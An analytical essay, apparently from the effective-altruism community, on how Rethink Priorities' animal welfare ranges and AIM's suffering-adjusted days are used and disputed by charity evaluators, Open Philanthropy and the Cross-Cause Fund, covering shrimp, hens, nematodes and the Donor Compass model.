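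Rethink Priorities has also published a second set of ranges, based only on neurophysiological evidence such as neuron counts, that reverses the ranking. It appears alongside a set from the project's main estimates in an example for the Moral Parliament, a tool that divides a budget among people with different moral views. Both sets assume that the animals are sentient. The last two columns show each range multiplied by the number of animals helped.

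| Animals | Helped per dollar | Main range | Neurophysiological range | Product, main | Product, neurophysiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 | 0.46 | 0.037 | 23 | 1.9 |
| Fish | 5 | 0.34 | 0.00084 | 1.7 | 0.004 |
| Shrimp | 1,500 | 0.2 | 0.00088 | 300 | 1.3 |
| Insects | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.00057 | 200 | 0.6 |

Shrimp lead chickens by 13 to one on the main figures and trail slightly on the others. After adjusting for the probability of sentience, roughly 0.9 for chickens and 0.43 for shrimp, shrimp lead by about six to one on the main figures and chickens lead by about three to one on the others.

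The 0.2 for shrimp is puzzling, since Duffy's figures imply about 0.44 if shrimp are sentient. A more serious limitation is that the example counts animals but not how much each one gains. On the pain estimates above, a hen that leaves a cage gains over 100 times as much on her own scale as a stunned shrimp gains on the shrimp's scale. Including this difference would put hens ahead even on the main figures, or roughly level with shrimp if each stunner runs for ten years.

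Risk aversion matters because money spent on an animal that feels nothing does no good. Helping more shrimp doesn't reduce this risk, because either the whole species can suffer or none of it can. A charity that stuns a billion shrimp faces the same 57% chance of having helped nobody as one that stuns a single shrimp. A donor who insists on a better-than-even chance of helping someone will therefore choose hens, however little it costs to help each shrimp.

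The tool uses a gentler form of risk aversion, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring better ones. Shrimp and insects stay well ahead under the main ranges even when risk aversion is strong, but chickens rank first under the neurophysiological ranges at every level of risk aversion. When a single budget has to reflect both sets of ranges and several levels of risk aversion, the result depends on the rule used to settle disagreements between them. Ranked-choice voting picks shrimp, while a rule that protects the worst-off view gives everything to chickens. In this example, the choice of ranges matters more than the attitude to risk, but only because shrimp are given such a large initial advantage.

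### Suffering-adjusted days

Charity evaluators usually don't convert animal suffering into DALYs. Ambitious Impact (AIM), which researches ideas for new charities and helps found them, defined its own unit in *SADs (Suffering-Adjusted Days)* (2024). One SAD is a day of disabling pain for one human. To estimate SADs, AIM multiplies the probability that a species is sentient, its welfare range, the time an animal spends in each of four grades of pain, and a weight for each grade. A second estimate, which has less influence on the result, assumes that suffering changes in proportion to mortality.

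AIM modifies Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. It blends versions with and without an adjustment for neuron count, weighting each by how much it trusts it, and combines its own older sentience estimates with those of Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities. It also allows for the view that the ranges shouldn't be applied on top of a sentience estimate, which is a sensible precaution because the published ranges already include one. Counting sentience twice would cut the shrimp figure by more than half but the chicken figure by only about a tenth.

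Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) used the welfare ranges in an earlier round of reviews as one measure of how much different animal groups matter. According to Grilo's *Debate* (2025), an ACE staff member confirmed that ACE's 2025 cost-effectiveness analyses would rely on Rethink Priorities' main ranges. Those analyses also used AIM's suffering-adjusted days.

Its results for the Shrimp Welfare Project depend heavily on whether it counts shrimp or SADs. It estimated that, per dollar, stunning helps about 10,000 shrimp and averts 48 SADs, while a smaller program that removes sludge from shrimp ponds in India helps about 1,000 shrimp and averts 729 SADs. Cleaner water can help a shrimp for most of its life, while stunning helps only at the end. The welfare range is the same for both programs, so it doesn't contribute to the difference.

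At 6 DALYs per year of disabling pain, 48 SADs come to about 0.8 DALYs, roughly 1/800 of Grilo's 639. The conversion is rough, because Animal Charity Evaluators warns that its 2025 SADs are not directly comparable with those of other organizations, but this can't explain such a large gap. Much of the gap comes from the pain weights. The evaluator based 45% of its weights on six academic estimates and 55% on surveys of effective altruists and animal advocates, whose answers were orders of magnitude higher than the academic estimates. Grilo pointed out that, under the academic estimates, an hour of excruciating pain is only as bad as seven hours of hurtful pain, which is two grades lower. He could not see how anyone would be indifferent between the two. His objection seems right even for people who find his own weights extreme.

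The weights have had a limited effect on recommendations. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Evaluation Criteria* divides the "Impact" criterion into cost-effectiveness and the strength of the reasoning and evidence behind a charity's programs. The evaluator gave the shrimp estimates only moderate weight. It recommended the charity largely because producers and seven of the 11 main British shrimp retailers had made commitments, and it argued that the possibility of shrimp sentience was too strong to dismiss. It also told Grilo that changing the pain weights would probably not have changed its 2025 recommendations.

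It said this was partly because it also looks at the number of animals helped per dollar, since SADs are new and speculative. Grilo replied that this favors small animals. A plain count gives a shrimp the same weight as a pig, which is far more than any of Rethink Priorities' estimates would give it, so using the count to hedge against uncertain species weights skews the results toward shrimp.

Other organizations use the ranges less directly. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, also evaluates charity evaluators. In 2024 it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' list of recommended charities, but it endorsed the evaluator's grants program and the EA Animal Welfare Fund. One online calculator estimates how much people would need to donate to offset the animals they eat. It uses SADs, but the species weights cancel out because it matches each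 kind of animal with a charity that helps the same kind.

In June, Fairless, Murar and Cox (2026) released new guidance on SADs in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*. AIM now prioritizes separate results for each grade of pain and keeps the combined figure for information only, because it doubts its own pain weights. Grilo asked whether AIM would also show results before any comparison between species, which he considers even more uncertain. Fairless said the team would think about it.

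Evaluators that keep using the ranges also have to decide which ones to use. Fischer wrote in July 2025 that his team now stands behind only what it published in the book, and Grilo urged staff at AIM and elsewhere to switch to the book's estimates. The book's mean is 0.40 for chickens and 0.27 for shrimp. The shrimp figure is almost nine times the 2023 median of 0.031, but only about 40% higher than the 2023 mean of 0.19. An evaluator that already used means would therefore need to change little. Using the 0.031 median was a problem even before the book came out, because the 2023 mean was about six times higher.

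### Nematodes and bacteria

If shrimp have a large total despite a small chance of sentience and a low welfare range, the same multiplication should give even larger totals for smaller and more numerous creatures. Grilo applied this reasoning to soil animals in 2025. Farmland generally supports fewer of them than the wild land it replaces, so almost anything that changes how much food people grow also changes the number of nematodes (tiny worms), mites and springtails. In *Debate* he estimated that cage-free campaigns affect these animals 28 times as much as they affect hens, and that GiveWell's top charities affect them 87,600 times as much as they affect people. He thought the effects were probably good, because fewer animals would have bad lives, but put the probability of that at only 58.7%.

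He argued that AIM, Animal Charity Evaluators, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and Rethink Priorities should consider these effects or explain why they don't. Joey Savoie, AIM's chief executive, replied that such fragile estimates aren't enough to change his mind. Fischer said the project was meant only to compare animals with good evidence of sentience, and that people should not apply the models beyond that purpose. He added that using the ranges doesn't commit people to maximizing expected value every time a tiny probability is multiplied by a huge number.

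Fischer also tried to show that the method doesn't guarantee high values for simple animals. He supposed a 0.5% chance that nematodes are sentient and gave them five of 80 traits, which produced a welfare range of 0.00027. Grilo replied that this was about 42 times his own estimate, and that even his estimate was high enough for nematodes to outweigh the animals that charities are trying to help. Anyone who wants to avoid Grilo's conclusion has to reject the method for nematodes or refuse to act on such small probabilities, and Fischer and Duffy do both.

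Grilo had relied on Rethink Priorities' earlier estimate of a 6.8% probability that nematodes are sentient. Duffy said this number came largely from her off-the-cuff reading of "probably not sentient" as 10–35%, and that the other people consulted had put the chance under 1% or 2%.

Grilo's *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025) went further, applying two of the project's nine models to bacteria and setting the other seven to zero. Assuming a 0.46% chance of sentience, which Grilo called speculative, it gave a bacterium a welfare range of at least 0.0000385. Multiplied by 10^30 bacteria, that comes to almost five quadrillion times the human total. The trait data came from a draft spreadsheet that Duffy said she had linked to by mistake. On the same data, a sentient nematode gets a higher range than a sentient shrimp in both models, which suggests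 the draft was not fit for comparing species.

Fischer replied that the models "simply aren't intended to be used the way you are using them". He said they don't apply when the probability of sentience is extremely low, though he conceded that he has no precise cutoff. He also said that "we only meant to issue the first word", and that the project was meant to help with questions such as whether donors can rule out insects entirely.

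The lack of a cutoff is a weakness, because Rethink Priorities published a figure for silkworms, whose estimated probability of sentience was 8.2%, barely above the 6.8% for nematodes. Duffy said that Fischer considered adult insects such as bees the limit, and included silkworms to see what the models implied. This is partly why the book has a shorter list of species. But people who took the silkworm figure from the 2023 table could not have known that Fischer didn't think the method really extended to silkworms.

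In November 2025 Fischer gave a more personal reason for stopping near insects: "I want to do good, not just good in expectation." He found the evidence for sentience in some insects reasonably compelling because it is broad and rich, and said that nothing like it exists for mites or springtails. He suspected that the probability of sentience "falls off a cliff" at some point. This evidence is a better basis for drawing a line than a neuron count or a round number, but the line would still include ants and termites, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to ignore soil animals. Ants have about as many neurons as fruit flies, and Grilo estimates that the effects of hen campaigns on ants and termites also exceed the effects on hens.

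In 2024 he planned to give his next annual donations to the Shrimp Welfare Project, but by July 2025 he preferred a fund for global health and development. He expected the fund to increase farmland and so reduce the number of microorganisms, though he put the chance that this would be beneficial at about 50%. He had also come to distrust the welfare ranges, and now takes the geometric mean of each one and the animal's neuron ratio. This lowers the welfare range of shrimp from 0.031 to 0.00017, which would cut his estimate for stunning from 639 DALYs per dollar to about 3.5.

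## What funders did with the figures

Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Moral Weight Project but didn't let the results decide how much it spent on animals. It recommended two grants to Rethink Priorities, totaling $315,500 over two years, for research on moral weight and on which beings matter morally. It hoped the results would help it compare grants within farm animal welfare and set priorities across causes. In 2023 it added $15,000 for the open-access rights to the project's book.

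Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, has said that the organization itself provided "the vast majority of the funding" for this and similar projects. By his figures, it spent a further $603,000 or so from individual donors and unrestricted funds on moral weight work from 2021 to 2023, which means Open Philanthropy paid for about 35% of that work. Most of the money came from elsewhere, but "vast majority" overstates the share for this project.

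### Why the ranges rarely changed a grant

In 2023, Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy should spend most of its neartermist budget on animals. Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't use Rethink Priorities' moral weights. Its own weights were lower and came partly from earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two people who had investigated the $315,500 in grants. Oehlsen said Open Philanthropy might revise its weights and would consider work from many sources if it did.

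A Forum user asked why anyone would fund research on moral weights and then give it no weight. Another commenter answered that research can be worth funding even if it only slightly shifts a very large budget, and that a funder needn't accept the conclusions of all the research it funds. That justifies the grants, but it doesn't address the user's complaint that Open Philanthropy seemed to have given the research no weight at all. This is harder to understand given that in 2022 Muehlhauser called his own numbers "extremely made up" and said it wouldn't be hard to produce more reasonable moral weights.

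Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal program and was the other investigator on the grants, later said the program relied on point estimates that Muehlhauser had produced internally. These fall more steeply from humans to small animals than Rethink Priorities' estimates do. Bollard's team sometimes tested grants for particular species against both sets, but he said this "hasn't often been action-guiding". The program already spent most of its money on chickens and fish, the most numerous farmed vertebrates, and other factors, which he didn't specify, limited its invertebrate grants more than the welfare ranges did.

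The ranges could have mattered more to the split between animals and people, but Open Philanthropy set that split through *worldview diversification* rather than by comparing the two directly. It divided money into buckets for different moral outlooks and tried to do the most good with each bucket by that outlook's standards. Within each area, it tried to make the last dollar of every grant equally effective. It evidently had some estimate of how animals and people compared, since it had told Simnegar that the gap was within one order of magnitude, but this estimate didn't determine the budget.

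These statements all date from before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has since changed its weights or its limits on invertebrate grants.

### A fund built on explicit weights

On May 20, 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund. It pools donations and divides them among other funds that work on global health, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks such as pandemics, nuclear war, and AI. The three recipients that work on animals are the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two Navigation Fund programs, one of them devoted to cage-free campaigns.

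At launch, animal welfare received 46% of the money. One commenter objected that this was 2.5 times the share for human welfare, which implies about 18% for global health and 36% for catastrophic risks. On those figures, animals got roughly 70% of the money for present problems, compared with an average of 17% at Open Philanthropy by Simnegar's count. Simnegar had asked for this kind of majority, but this funder is far smaller than Open Philanthropy. Webster announced in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round had distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. If animals still got 46%, their share was about $320,000, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's two research grants.

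The model behind the split has four steps. It first estimates what each fund achieves per dollar, in units suited to its work. For animal funds, the unit is a year of suffering averted, counted separately for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates.

The estimate for hens shows how much judgment goes into this step. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement of the first round, Duffy said she had combined two estimates for The Humane League, an advocacy group. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated 11 hens helped per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The group had reported 2 hens per dollar but claimed no credit for speeding up reforms, so she multiplied its figure by 6 to 15. She then cut the result by 70%, because new spending probably does less than past spending. She gave the two estimates equal weight and arrived at 10 hens per dollar, well below titotal's 25.

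Grilo pointed out that Animal Charity Evaluators' figure also describes average spending, so it needs a discount too, though perhaps a smaller one. Applying the full 70% discount to both figures would reduce the 10 to about 5. Duffy agreed that the effect of new spending is what matters and hoped to find better estimates, but she said other inputs matter more to the fund's split.

The second step scores each fund under a set of worldviews. A worldview combines weights for animals and people with an attitude to risk and a view on how much the distant future counts. The model multiplies each benefit by its moral weight and by a discount for when it occurs, then adds up the results. At launch the model had 14 worldviews, each with a *credence*, the probability that Rethink Priorities gives it. Five worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

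The third step combines the worldviews' preferences. Since there is no agreed way to do this, the model used nine methods at launch and averaged their answers, giving more weight to those the team trusted more. The fourth step accounts for diminishing returns. The model allocates an assumed $200 million budget in $2 million increments, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money, until another fund becomes the better choice.

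The $200 million assumption matters because the first round was smaller than a single increment. Rethink Priorities tells donors that their gifts form part of a "megadonor", but only $700,000 has been distributed so far, about a third of 1% of the assumed budget. According to Rethink Priorities, animal funds don't get more partly because they run out of excellent opportunities sooner than global health funds do. That limit matters little with so small a budget, so a run using the actual amount might well give animals more than 46%.

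### How much the animal weights matter

Rethink Priorities says the Moral Weight Project underlies the fund, but the model doesn't just copy the 2023 table. Duffy said the animal weights vary widely across the 14 worldviews, and the team publishes them in a spreadsheet of default inputs. This is consistent with Fischer's caution that people who reject the project's assumptions shouldn't use its figures as moral weights, since the worldviews don't all have to share those assumptions.

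Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives a simplified example that divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews. Animal advocates have 40% of the credence and give chickens a weight of 0.4, fish 0.3, shrimp 0.1 and other invertebrates 0.05. A group that cares about the long-run future, with 45%, and one that favors GiveWell's charities, with 15%, give animals no weight. The animal weights are illustrative, not the fund's defaults. The chicken figure matches the book's mean, and the shrimp figure lies between the 2023 median and mean.

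The example uses the simplest method of combining views, in which the money is divided among worldviews in proportion to the team's credence in each. Animal funds get 40% because that is the team's credence in the advocate's worldview. Doubling all four animal weights would change nothing, because the advocate already gives everything to animals and the balance between species would stay the same. Under this method, the team's credence in animal-friendly worldviews affects the total for animals much more than the exact welfare ranges do. The method is close to Open Philanthropy's system of buckets, except that Rethink Priorities publishes the numbers.

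Other methods can give very different results. *Maximize expected choiceworthiness* averages the worldviews' scores for each fund instead of dividing the money between worldviews. In another of the examples, a worldview with 20% credence gives a biosecurity fund a score of about 10^31, because preventing extinction would allow so many future people to live. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000 under both worldviews. Dividing the money by credence gives the biosecurity fund 20%, while averaging the scores gives it everything. The size of a weight can matter a great deal under this method, though no plausible animal weight would bring a fund's score close to 10^31.

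Attitudes to risk matter at least as much. One risk profile discounts outcomes starting at the 97.5th percentile and gives no weight to those above the 99.9th. Using it turns the biosecurity fund's score negative but lowers GiveWell's by only about 1%. Someone with an animal-friendly worldview and this attitude to risk has little reason to fund work on catastrophic risks, however many future people they care about.

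Rethink Priorities explains the large animal share in its *Frequently asked questions*. Most individuals who can plausibly suffer are animals, some programs help very many of them cheaply, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Animals don't get everything because future people also have value, animals may matter far less than humans, and animal funds have limited room for more money.

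The number of animals is the weakest of these reasons. It doesn't make an extra dollar more effective unless it also lowers the cost of helping each animal, and the team lists low cost separately. It could also mean that good opportunities last longer, but the team says that animal funds run out of them sooner. The observable effects are a better reason, at least for cage-free campaigns, because people can check whether companies keep their commitments but can't check the animal weights in the same way.

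The team also acknowledges that small changes in the weights of invertebrates can "substantially shift the animal welfare allocation", because so many of them are involved. In the simplified example, raising the weight for shrimp alone would mostly move money from cage-free work to funds that help shrimp. Under methods that average scores, it could also increase the total for animals. In May, Duffy said a detailed sensitivity analysis would come out soon. The team was still working on it in November, so there is no published measure of how large these shifts are.

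Chris Leong doubted that 46% should go to ordinary animal work when AI might make current charities irrelevant. Davis replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, a figure he chose after informally asking several people, and that raising the cut to 90% wouldn't substantially change what animals get. A 90% cut would leave animal funds with a sixth of their previous scores, so their share seems to depend heavily on credences and attitudes to risk. This is only a partial test, because the cut applies equally to global health and so doesn't show how the split between animals and people would respond to lower animal weights.

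### What changed by November

By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had revised several parts of the model, as Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains.

| Part of the model | At launch | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an animal matters morally | Combined with its weight | Separate from its weight |
| Benefit with a weight of 1 | A year of human life | A human year lived with disability |
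| Methods of combining worldviews | Nine | Six |
| Effect of AI on other work | One discount, set at 40% | A multiplier for each fund, which can exceed 1 |

The first change lets donors who dislike risk see the chance of helping nobody, which they can't see in sentience-adjusted figures. With separate inputs, a cautious worldview can favor hens over shrimp even when the expected benefits are equal. But the 2023 figures already include the chance of sentience, so anyone who enters them as the new conditional weights will count it twice.

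The change of unit also changes what a weight means. In the simplified example, a human year lived with disability had a weight of 0.8, so a chicken weight of 0.4 made a year of a chicken's suffering half as important as that human year. In the November version, the same weight makes it 40% as important. This is closer to how a welfare range works, since both sides of the comparison are now years of suffering or disability.

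### Disagreements about the fund

Nick Laing, who had argued in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* that the project's choices favored animals, raised a similar concern about the fund. He asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests based on their past work. On his reading, half had been strong advocates for animal welfare, two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project, and none had a special interest in global health. He thought a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needed a more balanced team, especially now that it was directing donations.

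Davis replied that Laing had misidentified the people involved. The project lead, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis had started a global health charity and managed money for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Global health researchers had also commented on the assumptions. He compared Laing's method to suspecting GiveWell of bias because many of its staff had worked on malaria, when GiveWell might have hired them because malaria is important. He asked Laing to identify specific inputs that were wrong.

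Laing's mistake about the team was understandable, since he had used the staff page linked from the fund's website. Rethink Priorities now describes the project team as "drawn mostly from" its Worldview Investigations Team, which is the group on that page, and its Interdisciplinary Research Team. Davis is right that past topics are weak evidence of bias, and he said that people in all three cause areas had accused his staff of favoring the others. His request for specific errors works well for inputs such as hens per dollar, where Grilo's questions led Duffy to correct a misprint. But the credence in a worldview can't be checked against a measurement, so who chooses it matters more, and Laing's wish for a wider range of starting opinions is reasonable. Laing still thought that far more effective altruist money should go to animals.

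The fund also has financial ties to its recipients. The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which by Laing's count gets 13% of the money, has given grants to Rethink Priorities, as has the Navigation Fund. A Rethink Priorities employee advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund but takes no part in its decisions about grants to Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities discloses these ties and says that nobody outside it helped choose the recipients.

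Grilo objected to the question about animals in the Donor Compass, a free quiz that runs the model with a donor's own answers. The question has four options. The lowest is "Only humans matter", and the next lowest values a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. Grilo said that he, Laing, Trammell and the philosopher William MacAskill all put shrimp well below 0.1% but above zero. Weighting by neuron count would put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human.

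The gap matters for shrimp stunning. Using Rethink Priorities' pain weights and the 2023 median welfare range, Grilo calculated a benefit of about 0.8 DALYs per dollar. If a shrimp's welfare range is 0.1% of a human's, the benefit falls to about 0.026, slightly above the 0.02 for malaria nets. If it is a millionth of a human's, nets are almost 800 times as cost-effective as stunning. The quiz therefore has no option for people who give shrimp some weight but would still clearly prefer nets. They could choose "Only humans matter" and get nearly the right answer on shrimp, but that option also gives hens no weight, even though titotal found cage-free campaigns about as cost-effective as nets when using neuron counts.

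Davis agreed that more low options could be valuable. He said the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers and might reconsider. He added that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode, which accepts any weights. Grilo answered that the default options should cover the range of reasonable disagreement, and suggested merging the two middle options to make room for one based on neuron counts. This swap wouldn't lengthen the quiz, so simplicity is a weak reason to reject it.

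He also asked why the model counts effects more than 500 years away but leaves out soil ants and termites, which he thinks cage-free campaigns affect more than they affect hens. Duffy replied that researchers have frameworks for modeling extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, but nobody knows whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad. That is a fair reason to leave soil animals out of a first version. Laing thought the distant future was also too uncertain to model and would have excluded both.

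### Other grantmakers

The funds receiving the animal money show little sign of using the welfare ranges to choose their own grants. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund credits research by Rethink Priorities with revealing the neglect of farmed shrimp. The fund's grants then helped launch the Shrimp Welfare Project, but that charity dates from 2021, so the 2023 ranges can't have prompted its launch. There is also no public evidence that the Navigation Fund uses the ranges. The Cross-Cause Fund can use animal weights to decide how much money these grantmakers receive without affecting how they spend it.

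Rethink Priorities' *Broadening our moral circles* says that "some foundations and governments" have begun using the table, but the only grantmaker or evaluator it names is Animal Charity Evaluators. It also says that some American and Dutch agencies are looking into whether the findings could improve their decisions, which is a weaker claim than saying they use them.

Some of the estimates' influence may not be public. One researcher who advises donors outside effective altruism wrote that he had considerably revised his comparison of human and animal welfare after Rethink Priorities published its estimates. He did not publish the comparison because answering comments would take too much time from his other work.
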